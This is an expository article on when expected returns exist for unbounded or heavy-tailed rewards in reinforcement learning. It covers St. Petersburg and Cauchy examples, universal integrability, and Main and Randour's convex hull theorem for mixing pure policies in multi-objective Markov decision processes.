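# Expected returns for unbounded or non-integrable rewards in reinforcement learning

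## When an expected return exists

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The return is a single number that summarises one complete run, such as the sum of the rewards or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. The environment and often the agent behave randomly, so the return varies from run to run. Researchers therefore usually judge an agent by its expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

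The expected return is the average of the returns from all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. This average always exists when there are finitely many possible runs. A process that can go on forever usually has infinitely many, and then the weighted sum may grow without limit or have no value. Bounded rewards and discounting together rule out both problems. Many problems of interest lack bounded rewards or discounting, so for them the existence of an expected return has to be checked.

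### A process with two states

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state's distribution depends only on the current state and action.

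*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2026), a paper on which expected returns the policies of a process can reach, gives a small example. The process has two states, here called "working" and "done", and two actions, "try" and "wait". Trying moves the process from working to done with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Waiting never changes the state. The return is a cost, so smaller is better. Each action adds 1 to it until the process is done, and a run that never gets there has infinite cost.

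The history is the sequence of states and actions so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history (formal-methods papers call it a strategy). A pure policy never randomises, though it may use memory. "Always try" and "try ten times, then wait for ever" are both pure. A mixed policy draws one pure policy at random at the start and follows it for the whole run. An agent can also randomise at each step, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between trying and waiting. A starting state and a policy together determine exactly one probability distribution over complete runs, by a theorem of Ionescu Tulcea. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) relies on this theorem. The expected return is the expectation of the return under that distribution.

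Under "always try", a run has cost n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the mean cost is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. The same value follows from x = 1 + x/2, where x is the mean, because the first attempt has cost 1 and half the time leaves the agent where it began. A policy that tries n times and then waits forever has a 1/2ⁿ chance of never finishing. Any positive chance of an infinite cost makes the mean infinite, even when n = 20 and that chance is about one in a million.

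Main and Randour use the example to show that the mean cost can jump in the limit. As n grows, the policy that gives up after n attempts agrees with "always try" for longer and converges to it. The mean cost is infinite for every n, but it is 2 for "always try".

### Randomising once or at every step

Kuhn's theorem, a result from game theory, shows that from a given starting state, an agent can produce exactly the same distributions over runs by randomising at each step as it can with a mixed policy.

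The two-state process illustrates why. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between trying and waiting. It could instead toss all the coins in advance and follow the infinite list of results. Each list is a pure policy, so drawing a list at random is a mixed policy. Both methods produce the same distribution of runs, in which each step finishes the job with probability 1/4 and the mean cost is 4. Lists with only finitely many attempts have an infinite mean cost, but there are only countably many of them and their total probability is zero.

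The equivalence requires an agent with unlimited memory of everything it has observed and done. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, studied agents with finite memory, for which different ways of randomising are no longer interchangeable. The coin-tossing agent needs no memory if it tosses the coin at each step, but its mixed counterpart must randomise over uncountably many pure policies, infinitely many of which need infinite memory. When the question is only whether an expectation exists, we can allow unlimited memory, so either description will do. The mixed one is often handier, because the expected return of a mixed policy is the average of the expected returns of the pure policies it draws from, provided that average is defined.

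### Four outcomes

The return R has a positive part, R⁺ = max(R, 0), and a negative part, R⁻ = max(−R, 0). Both parts are non-negative, and R = R⁺ − R⁻.

A non-negative random variable always has an expectation if infinity is allowed as a value. This expectation is the least upper bound of the means of non-negative random variables that never exceed the original and take only finitely many values. Each of those means is a weighted sum. The positive and negative parts of the return, R⁺ and R⁻, therefore each have an expectation, finite or infinite. The expected return is defined as E[R] = E[R⁺] − E[R⁻] unless both terms are infinite, in which case it is undefined.

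| Mean of positive part | Mean of negative part | Expected return | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | finite | cost of always trying |
| infinite | finite | plus infinity | player's prize in the St. Petersburg lottery |
| finite | infinite | minus infinity | what the bank gains in the same lottery |
| infinite | infinite | undefined | Cauchy distribution |

Random's *Expected Value as an Integral*, a chapter of an online probability course, defines an expectation as existing exactly when at least one of the variable's positive and negative parts has a finite mean. An expectation of plus infinity therefore counts as existing.

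The St. Petersburg lottery is the classic example of it. Under the rules in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998), the bank flips a fair coin until it comes up tails and pays 2ⁿ dollars if that took n flips. The chance of exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected prize is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = +∞.

*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in a newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Cramér described a version with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each term of his sum is 1/2, so the total is still infinite, and he thought it absurd to pay that much for the game. The sum is infinite only because of huge prizes that almost nobody wins. In the version with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, where each term is 1, capping the prize at 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, reduces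 the expected prize to 31 dollars. The first thirty terms contribute 30 dollars, and all the longer runs, which win the capped prize, contribute one more.

The standard example of an undefined expectation is the Cauchy distribution, which has density 1/(π(1 + x²)) over the whole real line. It looks like a normal distribution with thicker tails and is symmetric around zero, but its mean is undefined because the positive and negative parts both diverge. The mean of the positive part is the integral of x/(π(1 + x²)) from zero to infinity. Up to a limit M, that integral equals ln(1 + M²)/(2π), which grows without bound as M increases. By symmetry, the same calculation applies to the negative part.

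Cutting off the tails of the Cauchy distribution gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on where they are cut. Integrating x times the density from −M to M gives 0 for every M, while integrating from −M to 2M gives a value that approaches ln 2/π, about 0.22, as M grows. Another method is to remove an equal share from each end of a distribution and let that share shrink to zero. According to *Probability theory* (2006), lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, this method gives the right expectation whenever one exists, finite or infinite, but can mislead when the positive and negative parts are both infinite. More data doesn't help either. The *Cauchy Distribution* page of NIST's handbook notes that a thousand observations estimate the mean no more accurately than one does.

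An expected return of plus or minus infinity is well defined, but it is a poor basis for choosing between policies. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) shows this with nearly the same two-state process. The agent chooses between an action that costs 1 per attempt and one that costs 2 per attempt, each succeeding half the time. The mean total costs are 2 and 4, so the cost-1 action is better on average. Now suppose the agent is risk-averse and assigns the value −2ᶜ to a run with total cost c. With the cost-1 action, n attempts have probability 1/2ⁿ and value −2ⁿ, so every term of the expected value is −1 and the sum is minus infinity, which is the St. Petersburg sum with its sign reversed. With the cost-2 action, the terms are −2, −4, −8 and so on, and the sum is again minus infinity. The two expectations are equal even though the cost-1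 action is better for every possible number of attempts.

### Unbounded rewards, unbounded returns and infinite means

People sometimes use "unbounded" for three properties: the reward of a single step may have no upper limit, the return of a whole run may have no upper limit, and the return may lack a finite mean. Neither of the first two determines whether the return has a finite mean.

If a process gives a reward of t at step t, and a discount factor of 1/2 multiplies that reward by 1/2ᵗ, the rewards are unbounded but the return is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2 on every run. *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* (2017) gives an example whose reward function is unbounded and even takes the value minus infinity. The model still satisfies the paper's assumptions, one of which reduces to the convergence of a series with terms t^(5/2)/2ᵗ. This series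 converges because the probabilities shrink faster than the rewards can grow.

Under "always try", the return is unbounded but has a finite mean. Each step costs 1 and a run can have any number of steps, so the total cost has no upper limit, but its mean is 2.

The mean total cost can also be infinite when the cost of each step is small. This already happens with the policies that give up, but some of their runs have infinite cost. Suppose instead that a walker starts one step from an exit and moves one step towards it or away from it on each toss of a fair coin, at a cost of 1 per step. The walker reaches the exit with probability 1, so the total cost is almost surely finite, but its mean is infinite. *Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2024) gives the running time of a program that simulates a random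 walk as a reason to allow infinite expected rewards in the theory from the outset. Such cases arise naturally in program verification, and excluding them in advance would require already knowing what the analysis is supposed to find out.

Whether an expected return exists depends on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. For a non-negative return, the mean equals the area under the graph of the probability that the return exceeds x, plotted against x. Under "always try", the cost exceeds n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the area is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. For the Pareto distribution, which starts at 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/xᵃ, the area is a/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise.

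The power a is the tail index. More generally, a return has tail index a if the chance that it exceeds a large x falls roughly as 1/xᵃ. Its mean is finite only if a exceeds 1, and its variance only if a exceeds 2. A Pareto return with a = 1.5 has a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. The St. Petersburg prize and the Cauchy distribution both have tail index 1, so neither has a finite mean. The random walk has an even heavier tail, with index 1/2, because the chance of still walking after n steps shrinks only like 1/√n.

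"Heavy-tailed" is a weaker description than any of these. It covers every distribution whose tail falls more slowly than any exponential, including a Pareto distribution with a = 10, whose mean and variance are both finite.

### Returns that have an expectation under every policy

So far the question has concerned one policy at a time. But a learning agent moves through many policies, and finding the best one requires comparing them all, so a guarantee should cover every policy. Main and Randour's 2026 paper uses two such guarantees. A return is universally integrable if its expectation is finite under every policy from every starting state. It is universally unambiguously integrable if its expectation is defined, though perhaps infinite, under every policy from every starting state.

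Universal integrability requires only a finite expectation under each policy separately, but it implies that, for each starting state, a single number bounds the mean absolute return of all policies. The proof adapts the St. Petersburg lottery. If there were no such bound for some starting state, then for every positive integer k, some pure policy would have a mean absolute return of at least 2ᵏ from that state. A mixed policy that chooses the kth of these policies with probability 1/2ᵏ would have an infinite mean absolute return, because each policy contributes at least 1 to the mean. This contradicts universal integrability.

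With an unambiguous return, two policies cannot have expectations of plus infinity and minus infinity from the same state, because tossing a coin at the start to choose between them would produce an undefined expectation. Main and Randour prove the slightly stronger result that, from each starting state, the expectations of all policies share a finite lower bound or a finite upper bound.

The shortest-path cost, a standard return, is the sum of costs until the process first reaches a target, and infinity if it never does, as in the two-state process.

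| Return | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded return | universally integrable | the mean lies within the same bounds |
| Probability of an event | universally integrable | the return is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not |
| Discounted sum of bounded rewards | universally integrable | its size is at most M/(1 − γ) |
| Long-run average of bounded rewards | universally integrable | its size is at most M |
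| Total of non-negative rewards | universally unambiguously integrable | the negative part is zero, but the total may be infinite |
| Shortest-path cost with non-negative weights | universally unambiguously integrable | the same, and a run may miss the target |
| Total reward or shortest-path cost with both signs | neither, in general | infinite gains and infinite losses can both have positive probability |

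A discounted return is the limit of its partial sums, so proving that its expectation is finite takes a short extra step. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses the dominated convergence theorem for this. The partial sums converge on every run and all stay within one fixed bound, so their limit has a finite expectation. The same argument applies to averages.

A return's class depends on the process as well as on the formula. Shortest-path cost in the two-state example is not universally integrable, because the agent can wait forever. Without the "wait" action, it would be. Restricting the process can also make totals of positive and negative rewards integrable. Feinberg and Piunovskiy consider processes whose mean stopping time is at most L under every policy. If every reward is at most M in absolute value, the expected total is at most M × L in absolute value. This bound does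 not cover the random walk, which stops with probability 1 but has an infinite mean stopping time.

Outside such processes, a total of positive and negative rewards can be undefined even without randomness. Liu and Koenig give a process with a single possible run, whose rewards are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 and has no limit. Main and Randour avoid this problem by defining the total as the limit inferior of the running total, the lowest value it keeps coming back to, which here is 0. In Liu and Koenig's next example, the rewards are +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. The running total climbs to infinity, so the expected return is plus infinity by any reasonable definition, even though the positive rewards alone sum to plus infinity and the negative ones alone to minus infinity. The example therefore fails a common textbook condition, which splits the individual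 rewards into positive and negative parts and requires one of the two sums to have a finite mean. That condition is sufficient for the expectation to exist but not necessary. A more accurate test splits the return of the whole run into positive and negative parts instead. If that test fails too, any repair has to replace either the total or the mean.

When a policy is evaluated on several returns at once, such as task reward and safety cost, its expected payoff vector lists the expectation of each. If every return is universally integrable, some mixture of finitely many pure policies has exactly the same vector. If the returns are only universally unambiguously integrable, such a mixture is guaranteed only to approximate it.

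### Quantiles and the average of the worst cases

If a return has a distribution, even a Cauchy distribution, then its probability of exceeding any given threshold exists, and so do its quantiles. A quantile is the smallest value such that at least a given share of outcomes fall at or below it, and the median is the 50% quantile. The St. Petersburg prize has a median of 2 dollars and a 99% quantile of 128 dollars. The standard Cauchy distribution has a median of 0, a 75% quantile of 1 and a 99% quantile of about 32.

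Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Under "always try", the worst quarter of runs cost 3 or more, with an average of 4. CVaR can be infinite, but only because of the bad tail. In the St. Petersburg game, where larger prizes are better, the worst half of games all pay 2 dollars, so the CVaR for that half is 2 dollars, however large the other prizes are. If the reward is Cauchy-distributed, the average over the worst 5% of runs is minus infinity.

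A policy can have a low 99% cost quantile but an infinite CVaR at the same level. Trying ten times and then waiting forever has a median cost of 1 and a 99% quantile of 7, the same as "always try". Only one run in 1,024 never finishes, which is too few to change either quantile. But these runs fall within the worst 1% of cases, so the CVaR at that level is infinite, as is the mean.

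## Commuting with two goals, where every expectation is finite

Main and Randour's 2026 paper opens with a commuter who wants to reach work on time and also to keep the average journey short. The commuter starts at home and can either cycle, which takes 30 minutes, or try to catch a train. Because of a strike, each attempt to catch the train takes 5 minutes and succeeds with probability 1/4. If the attempt fails, the commuter is at home again and chooses again. If it succeeds, the ride to work takes another 5 minutes.

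The problem has two returns. One equals 1 if the commuter arrives within 40 minutes and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of arriving on time. The other is the travel time, which the commuter wants to minimize. Travel time is unbounded, but under every policy the commuter makes at most four attempts on average, so its mean is finite. Both returns are universally integrable.

### What pure policies achieve

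Histories that end at home differ only in the number of failed attempts, so a pure policy is determined by a number n. The agent tries the train up to n times, then cycles if every attempt has failed. Cycling immediately corresponds to n = 0, and always taking the train corresponds to n = ∞.

A commuter who always takes the train needs four attempts on average, so the mean travel time is 4 × 5 + 5 = 25 minutes. A commuter who gives up after n failures reaches that point with probability (3/4)ⁿ, and then cycles for 30 minutes, whereas continuing to try for the train would take 25 on average. The mean travel time is therefore 25 + 5 × (3/4)ⁿ minutes.

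The train gets the commuter to work on time if one of the first seven attempts succeeds, because 7 × 5 + 5 = 40. The bicycle is fast enough after at most two failures, because 2 × 5 + 30 = 40. So the commuter is certain to be on time if n is 0, 1 or 2. If n is 3 or more, only the train can get the commuter there on time. The probability of being on time is then 1 − (3/4)ⁿ up to n = 7, and further attempts come too late to raise it.

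| Policy | Chance of arriving on time | Mean travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at once | 1 | 30 |
| One attempt, then cycle | 1 | 28.75 |
| Two attempts, then cycle | 1 | 27.81 |
| Three attempts, then cycle | 0.578 | 27.11 |
| Five attempts, then cycle | 0.763 | 26.19 |
| Seven attempts, then cycle | 0.867 | 25.67 |
| Always take the train | 0.867 | 25 |
| Even mix of "two attempts, then cycle" and "always take the train" | 0.933 | 26.41 |

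Suppose the commuter wants to be on time with probability above 0.9 and to have a mean travel time below 27 minutes. No pure policy achieves both, because the mean is at least 27.81 minutes with at most two attempts, and the chance of being on time is at most 0.867 with three or more. The even mix in the last row meets both limits, as does any mix of the same two policies that picks the train with probability between 29% and 74%. A safety test that sets a minimum task reward and a maximum cost poses the same kind of problem.

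Both policies in the mix start with two attempts, so the commuter can wait until both have failed before tossing the coin, but must then stick with the result. The limits hold only on average over the coin toss, because either result commits the commuter to a pure policy that breaks one of them. Mixing therefore doesn't help someone who needs both limits to hold every day, given that day's plan.

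### The convex hull theorem

Each policy corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are its chance of being on time and its mean travel time. Mixing two policies gives the points on the segment between them. Mixing any finite number of policies gives the convex hull of their points, which is the set of all weighted averages of finitely many of them. For the commuter's pure policies, the hull is a quadrilateral whose corners are cycling at once, two attempts, three attempts, and always taking the train. The useful edge runs from "always take the train" to "two attempts, then cycle". Along this edge, each extra percentage point of punctuality adds about 13 seconds to the mean travel time.

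Any mix of finitely many pure policies lies in this quadrilateral by definition. A policy that randomises at every step may not be a finite mix. Suppose the commuter tosses a fair coin each time at home to choose between the train and the bicycle. This is equivalent to drawing n at random, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for each n, so the policy is a mix of infinitely many pure policies. It arrives on time with probability 0.958 and takes 29 minutes on average. The definition covers only finite mixes, so it does not settle whether this policy also lies in the quadrilateral.

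By Theorem 7 of Main and Randour, if returns are universally integrable, meaning that their expectations are finite under every policy, then from any starting state the expected payoff vectors of all policies are exactly the convex hull of those of pure policies. Randomizing along the way therefore achieves no expected payoff vector that choosing a pure policy at random at the start can't. For instance, the coin-tossing commuter can get the same vector by choosing among three pure policies: cycling at once with probability 58%, making up to two attempts with probability 32%, and making up to three with probability 10% (rounded). If expectations can be infinite, a finite mix of pure policies may only approximate a policy's vector.

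An earlier version of the paper proved the theorem for finite processes in which the agent always sees the current state. The 2026 version also covers processes with countably many states and actions, and agents that see only part of the state.

The theorem equates only averages. The coin-tossing commuter will occasionally make ten attempts, while the equivalent mix never makes more than three, so their travel times have different distributions and can have different quantiles and variances. If a particular threshold matters, one can add the probability of crossing it to the list and apply the theorem to the longer vector, because that probability is the expectation of a bounded return.

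### Pure policies and priorities

The proof starts with an easier problem, in which vectors of returns are compared lexicographically. The first return decides, the second matters only if the first returns tie, and so on. A commuter who puts punctuality first and travel time second should make two attempts and then cycle, while one who puts travel time first should always take the train, and neither needs to choose at random.

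Theorem 4 generalises this: for universally integrable returns, every policy has a pure policy whose vector is at least as good lexicographically.

To see why, write any policy as a mixed policy and let q be its expected payoff vector, which is the average of the vectors of the pure policies it draws from. Suppose every pure policy's vector were lexicographically worse than q. Each would then match q up to some entry and be lower there. Let j be the earliest entry where this first difference occurs with positive probability. With probability 1, the vector of the policy drawn matches q on all entries before j and is no higher at j. With positive probability, it is strictly lower at j. The average at entry j is therefore lower than q's entry, which contradicts q being that average.

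Finite means are essential here, because numbers that are all below infinity can still have an infinite average.

### The proof of the theorem

One half of the theorem is immediate. An agent can carry out any mix of finitely many pure policies, so it can achieve every vector in the hull. The other half is that the hull contains every vector a policy can achieve. The argument for this uses hyperplanes. A hyperplane is the set of vectors for which some weighted sum of the entries has a fixed value, such as a line in the plane or a plane in space.

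1. *The hull comes arbitrarily close to every achievable vector.* If an achievable vector p were at a positive distance from the hull, a hyperplane would separate the two. Some weighted sum of the returns would then have a higher mean under p's policy than under any pure policy. But a weighted sum of the returns is a single return with a finite mean, so Theorem 4 rules this out.

2. *The hull contains every achievable vector that is not on the boundary.* The hull and the set of achievable vectors are both convex, and by step 1 they have the same limit points. Convex sets with the same limit points have the same interior. (If the sets are flat, like a segment in the plane, "interior" means the interior within the smallest flat space that contains them.)

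3. *Slicing isolates a boundary vector.* If q is on the boundary, some hyperplane touches the set at q without cutting through it, so q maximises the corresponding weighted sum. Keep only the achievable vectors on this hyperplane. If q is on the boundary of that slice too, choose another hyperplane that touches the slice at q, and slice again. Every cut lowers the dimension, so after at most d cuts, where d is the number of returns, q is in the interior of what remains. The remaining slice may be just q itself, and a single point counts as its own interior.

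4. *Step 1 also works inside the slice.* Suppose an achievable vector p in the slice were at a positive distance from the part of the hull that lies in the slice. One more weighted sum would separate them. List the weighted sums in the order of the cuts, put the new one last, and apply Theorem 4 to this list. Some pure policy does at least as well as p's policy lexicographically. Since p already has the best possible values for the earlier sums, the pure policy has to tie on them, which puts its vector in the slice. It must then do at least as well as p on the last sum, which contradicts the separation. So inside the slice, the hull and the set of achievable vectors have the same limit points and hence the same interior, and q is in both.

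The commuter's even mix illustrates steps 3 and 4. It lies on the useful edge of the quadrilateral, and the line through that edge corresponds to the score 21.07 × (chance of being on time) − (mean travel time). "Always take the train" and "two attempts, then cycle" tie for the highest score, so every mix of them also has that score. One cut reduces the problem to this edge, and the even mix lies inside it, between the pure policies at its ends.

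The same example shows why optimising a fixed weighted sum never requires randomisation. For any weights, some pure policy does at least as well as the mix. Randomisation helps only with requirements like the commuter's two limits, which no single score can replace.

Every corner of the set, meaning an achievable vector that is not a weighted average of other achievable vectors, can be achieved by a pure policy (Corollary 11).

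### How many policies to mix

By the theorem, a finite mix of pure policies is enough, and Corollary 16 bounds its size. For d returns, mixing at most d + 1 pure policies can match any achievable vector of expected returns exactly, and mixing at most d can match or beat it on every return, regardless of the size of the process.

The bound of d + 1 comes from Carathéodory's theorem. If a mix uses more than d + 1 pure policies, then because their vectors have only d dimensions, we can raise some of the probabilities and lower others without changing the average vector or the total probability. We continue this shift until one probability reaches zero, then drop that policy. Repeating this leaves at most d + 1 policies.

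The agent needs one fewer policy if it only has to match or beat the target vector in every entry. When returns are written so that larger is better, all entries of the target can be raised by the same amount until it reaches the boundary of the polygon (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) spanned by the vectors in the mix. The boundary consists of faces with dimension at most d − 1, so by Carathéodory's argument, d policies are enough to achieve that boundary point. This is a special case of Theorem 15, which gives both bounds for any finite mix, even when some of the expectations are infinite.

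With a single return, one pure policy can match or beat any policy, so randomisation is unnecessary. With two returns, the commuter may need to mix three pure policies to match a vector of expected returns, and two to match or beat it. Matching the coin-tosser takes a mix of three, but the pure policy of making two attempts and then taking the bicycle beats the coin-tosser because it is both more punctual and faster on average. The commuter must mix two pure policies to be on time with probability above 0.9 and take under 27 minutes on average.

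### A set with infinitely many corners

The commuter's set is a polygon, but even a process with four states and no randomness can give a set with infinitely many corners. In Example 8 of Main and Randour, there are two discounted returns with different discount factors, 3/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The agent can earn 1 per step towards the second return for as long as it likes and then switch permanently to earning 1 per step towards the first. It also gets a one-off bonus of 1 towards the first return at the start. Switching after r steps gives the vector

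(1 + 4 × (3/4)ʳ, 2 − 2 × (1/2)ʳ).

For r = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this is (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and about (2.69, 1.75). As r grows, these points approach (1, 2), which is the result of never switching. The agent can also take a separate route without the bonus, which gives (0, 2).

In the earlier version, Main and Randour prove that each of these points is a corner. Apart from (0, 2), they lie on the curve y = 2 − 2 × ((x − 1)/4)ᵏ with k = log 2 / log(4/3), about 2.41. The curve falls from left to right and bends downwards throughout, so any segment between two of its points runs below it, and no point on the curve is an average of others. Infinitely many corners cluster near (1, 2).

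This example shows why the proof needs priorities rather than one weighted sum. A weighted sum can't single out every corner as the unique best vector, because no choice of weights does so for (1, 2). Even if the second return counts a thousand times as much as the first, switching after 16 steps is better than never switching. By then little of the second return is left to gain, while more of the first remains because it is discounted more slowly. For any positive weight on the first return, a late enough switch is better than never switching. If that weight is zero, (1, 2) ties with (0, 2). Ranking vectors by the second return, and using the first only to break ties, makes (1, 2) the unique best vector.

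The difference in discount factors is essential. Feinberg and Piunovskiy note that if all returns have the same discount factor and the process has finitely many states and actions, the set of achievable vectors is the convex hull of the vectors of pure memoryless policies. There are finitely many such policies, so the set has finitely many corners.

### Memory

The theorem limits the mix to at most d + 1 pure policies, but it doesn't limit the memory each one needs. In the discounted example, switching after r steps requires counting to r, and the corners near (1, 2) require arbitrarily high counts. Randomisation can't replace the counter, because any policy that produces more than one run with positive probability averages several vectors, and Main and Randour show that the result is never a corner.

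Memory can matter even for simple goals. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives a small process with two targets. Pure memoryless policies reach the targets with probabilities 0.7 and 0.7, or reach one for certain and the other never. A pure policy that tracks whether a particular state has been visited reaches one target with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.8. With more targets, an agent may need both randomisation and memory that grows exponentially with the number of targets.

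Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure memoryless policy can meet given limits is NP-complete, even with two goals, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Their proof encodes the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. For the numbers 3, 5 and 7, the process starts by moving to one of three states with probabilities 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15, and in each state the agent chooses between two targets. A pure policy can split the probability between the targets 8/15 to 7/15, because 3 + 5 = 8, but it can't split it 9/15 to 6/15. An agent that can randomise its choices can produce any split. If policies may use both randomisation and memory, and the number of goals is fixed, the problem can be solved efficiently.

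Even so, there are practical reasons to avoid choosing by coin flip. Delgrange and colleagues point out that randomised behaviour is harder to reproduce and debug, and that people often dislike it in medicine. A manufacturer also wants every unit of a product to have the same design.

On the other hand, randomizing can reduce the memory a policy needs. Main and Randour describe a process with one state and two actions, in which the agent succeeds if its sequence of actions never settles into a repeating cycle. An agent that chooses by a fair coin toss at every step succeeds with probability 1 and needs no memory. A pure policy with finite memory always fails because its actions eventually cycle, but one with infinite memory can succeed, for example by taking the second action after longer and longer runs of the first. The theorem holds in this process only because it allows pure policies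 with infinite memory.

### Optima that nobody reaches

The theorem describes the set of achievable vectors but does not guarantee that the set contains its boundary. If the set does not, there may be no best policy, even if every return is bounded.

The earlier version has an example with a discount factor of 3/4. The agent waits in one state and earns 1 per step towards the first return. At any time it can move to a second state, where it earns 1 per step towards the second return forever. Moving after r steps gives returns of (4 − 4 × (3/4)ʳ, 4 × (3/4)ʳ), and never moving gives (0, 0). If the agent moves after ten steps, the first return is about 3.77. Waiting longer before moving brings it as close to 4 as the agent likes, but no policy reaches 4, so an agent that cares only about the first return has no optimal policy.

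This set contains vectors that are not averages of its corners. The vectors of the pure policies that eventually move all lie on the segment from (0, 4) to (4, 0), but (4, 0) itself is not achievable. The vector (2, 2) is achievable, for instance by moving after two steps with probability 5/9 and after three with probability 4/9. But the only corners are (0, 0) and (0, 4), and no average of those is (2, 2). The proof therefore had to treat boundary vectors one slice at a time, because finding a pure policy for each corner would not have been enough.

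The trouble arises because two runs can agree for ten thousand steps and still have first returns of almost 4 and exactly 0. Main and Randour call a return continuous if runs that agree for long enough have returns that are close. They prove in Theorem 22 that the set of achievable vectors is closed and bounded if the process is finite, the returns are continuous and their squares are universally integrable. Every achievable vector is then matched or exceeded in every component by a Pareto-optimal one, meaning one where no policy can raise one component without lowering another. The commuter's returns meet these conditions, as do the discounted returns with infinitely many corners. It is an open question whether the condition on squares is necessary when the returns themselves are universally integrable.

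### When the state replaces the coin

In some processes, an agent never needs to choose its actions at random, because the environment already provides enough randomness. A process is atomless if each state has probability zero, at the start and after every step. Typical examples have states that vary continuously, such as temperature or position.

Theorem 2.3 of Feinberg and Piunovskiy covers atomless processes with bounded rewards and a common discount factor. For every policy, there is a deterministic policy with the same expected payoff vector, where "deterministic" means that the policy chooses each action from the current state alone, without randomizing. The payoff vectors of deterministic policies therefore already form a convex set.

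In the simplest case, the starting state is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses once between an action that gives a reward of (1, 0) and one that gives (0, 1). To get an expected reward of (0.3, 0.7), it can take the first action if the number is below 0.3 and the second otherwise. In general the rewards also depend on the state, and the agent has to match several averages with a single division of the states. For one-step problems, this is possible by Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a result about the values that atomless measures can take. Over many steps it is harder, because each choice also affects which states come next. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that one can move gradually from any deterministic policy to any other while the vector of expected returns changes continuously. With one return, the achievable values therefore form an interval. Induction on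 the number of returns extends the result to several returns, and Lyapunov's theorem for the usual state spaces is a special case.

The starting distribution is fixed throughout and must also be atomless. A commuter who always starts from the same front door doesn't meet this condition and still needs the coin.

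## Collecting before stopping, where the expectation can be infinite

The commuter's returns have finite means under every policy, so a mix of finitely many pure policies can match any policy exactly. Main and Randour show that this can fail in a process with two states, one return and no chance events. The agent starts in a "collecting" state, where it can wait or stop. Waiting adds 1 to its total and keeps it in that state. Stopping moves it to a "stopped" state, where it collects nothing more. The return is the total if the agent eventually stops, and 0 if it never does.

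A pure policy in this process is just a number of steps to wait. Waiting r steps and then stopping gives a return of r, and waiting forever gives 0. Every pure policy therefore has a finite return, but none is best, because waiting one step longer before stopping always adds 1. (Some utility functions likewise leave agents that consider every computable world without an optimal policy.)

### A lottery built from the agent's own randomness

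Now suppose the agent draws its waiting time at random. It waits 2ʳ steps with probability 1/2ʳ⁺¹, so it waits one step with probability 1/2, two steps with probability 1/4, four steps with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected return is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + … = +∞.

These are the prizes and probabilities of Cramer's version of the St. Petersburg lottery. The process is deterministic, so the lottery's randomness comes from the agent's own choices. The agent still stops with probability 1, and its return is finite on every run where it stops.

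The agent can decide when to stop as it goes, instead of drawing the waiting time in advance. In the earlier version of their paper, Main and Randour get the same distribution by tossing a fair coin after 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps and stopping at the first heads. The mean can also be infinite without powers of two. If an agent that reaches the kth step stops after it with probability 1/(k + 1), the chance that its return exceeds n is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), so the mean is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

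Both policies need unlimited memory because they have to count steps. A policy with finite memory has a finite expected return in this process, since the probability that it stops at exactly step n falls exponentially as n grows.

| Policy | Mean return | Median | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 1,000 steps, then stop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before each step, stop with probability 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
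| Wait 2ʳ steps with probability 1/2ʳ⁺¹ | infinite | 1 | 64 |
| After the kth step, stop with probability 1/(k + 1) | infinite | 1 | 99 |

The lottery has an infinite expected return, which is higher than that of any pure policy. It is optimal only in the sense that no expected return can be greater. Waiting 1,000 steps gives a higher return than the lottery in 1,023 runs out of 1,024, and adding a million steps to every waiting time in the lottery would improve every run but leave the expectation infinite.

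The earlier version also has a variant with two returns. The first is 1 if the agent stops and 0 otherwise, and the second is the total it collects, whether or not it stops. Waiting r steps and then stopping gives (1, r), and waiting forever gives (0, ∞). A pure policy can therefore either stop for certain or have an infinite expected total, but not both, while the lottery achieves (1, ∞). For the commuter, some pure policy is always at least as good lexicographically, but that result fails here.

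### A common bound for all pure policies

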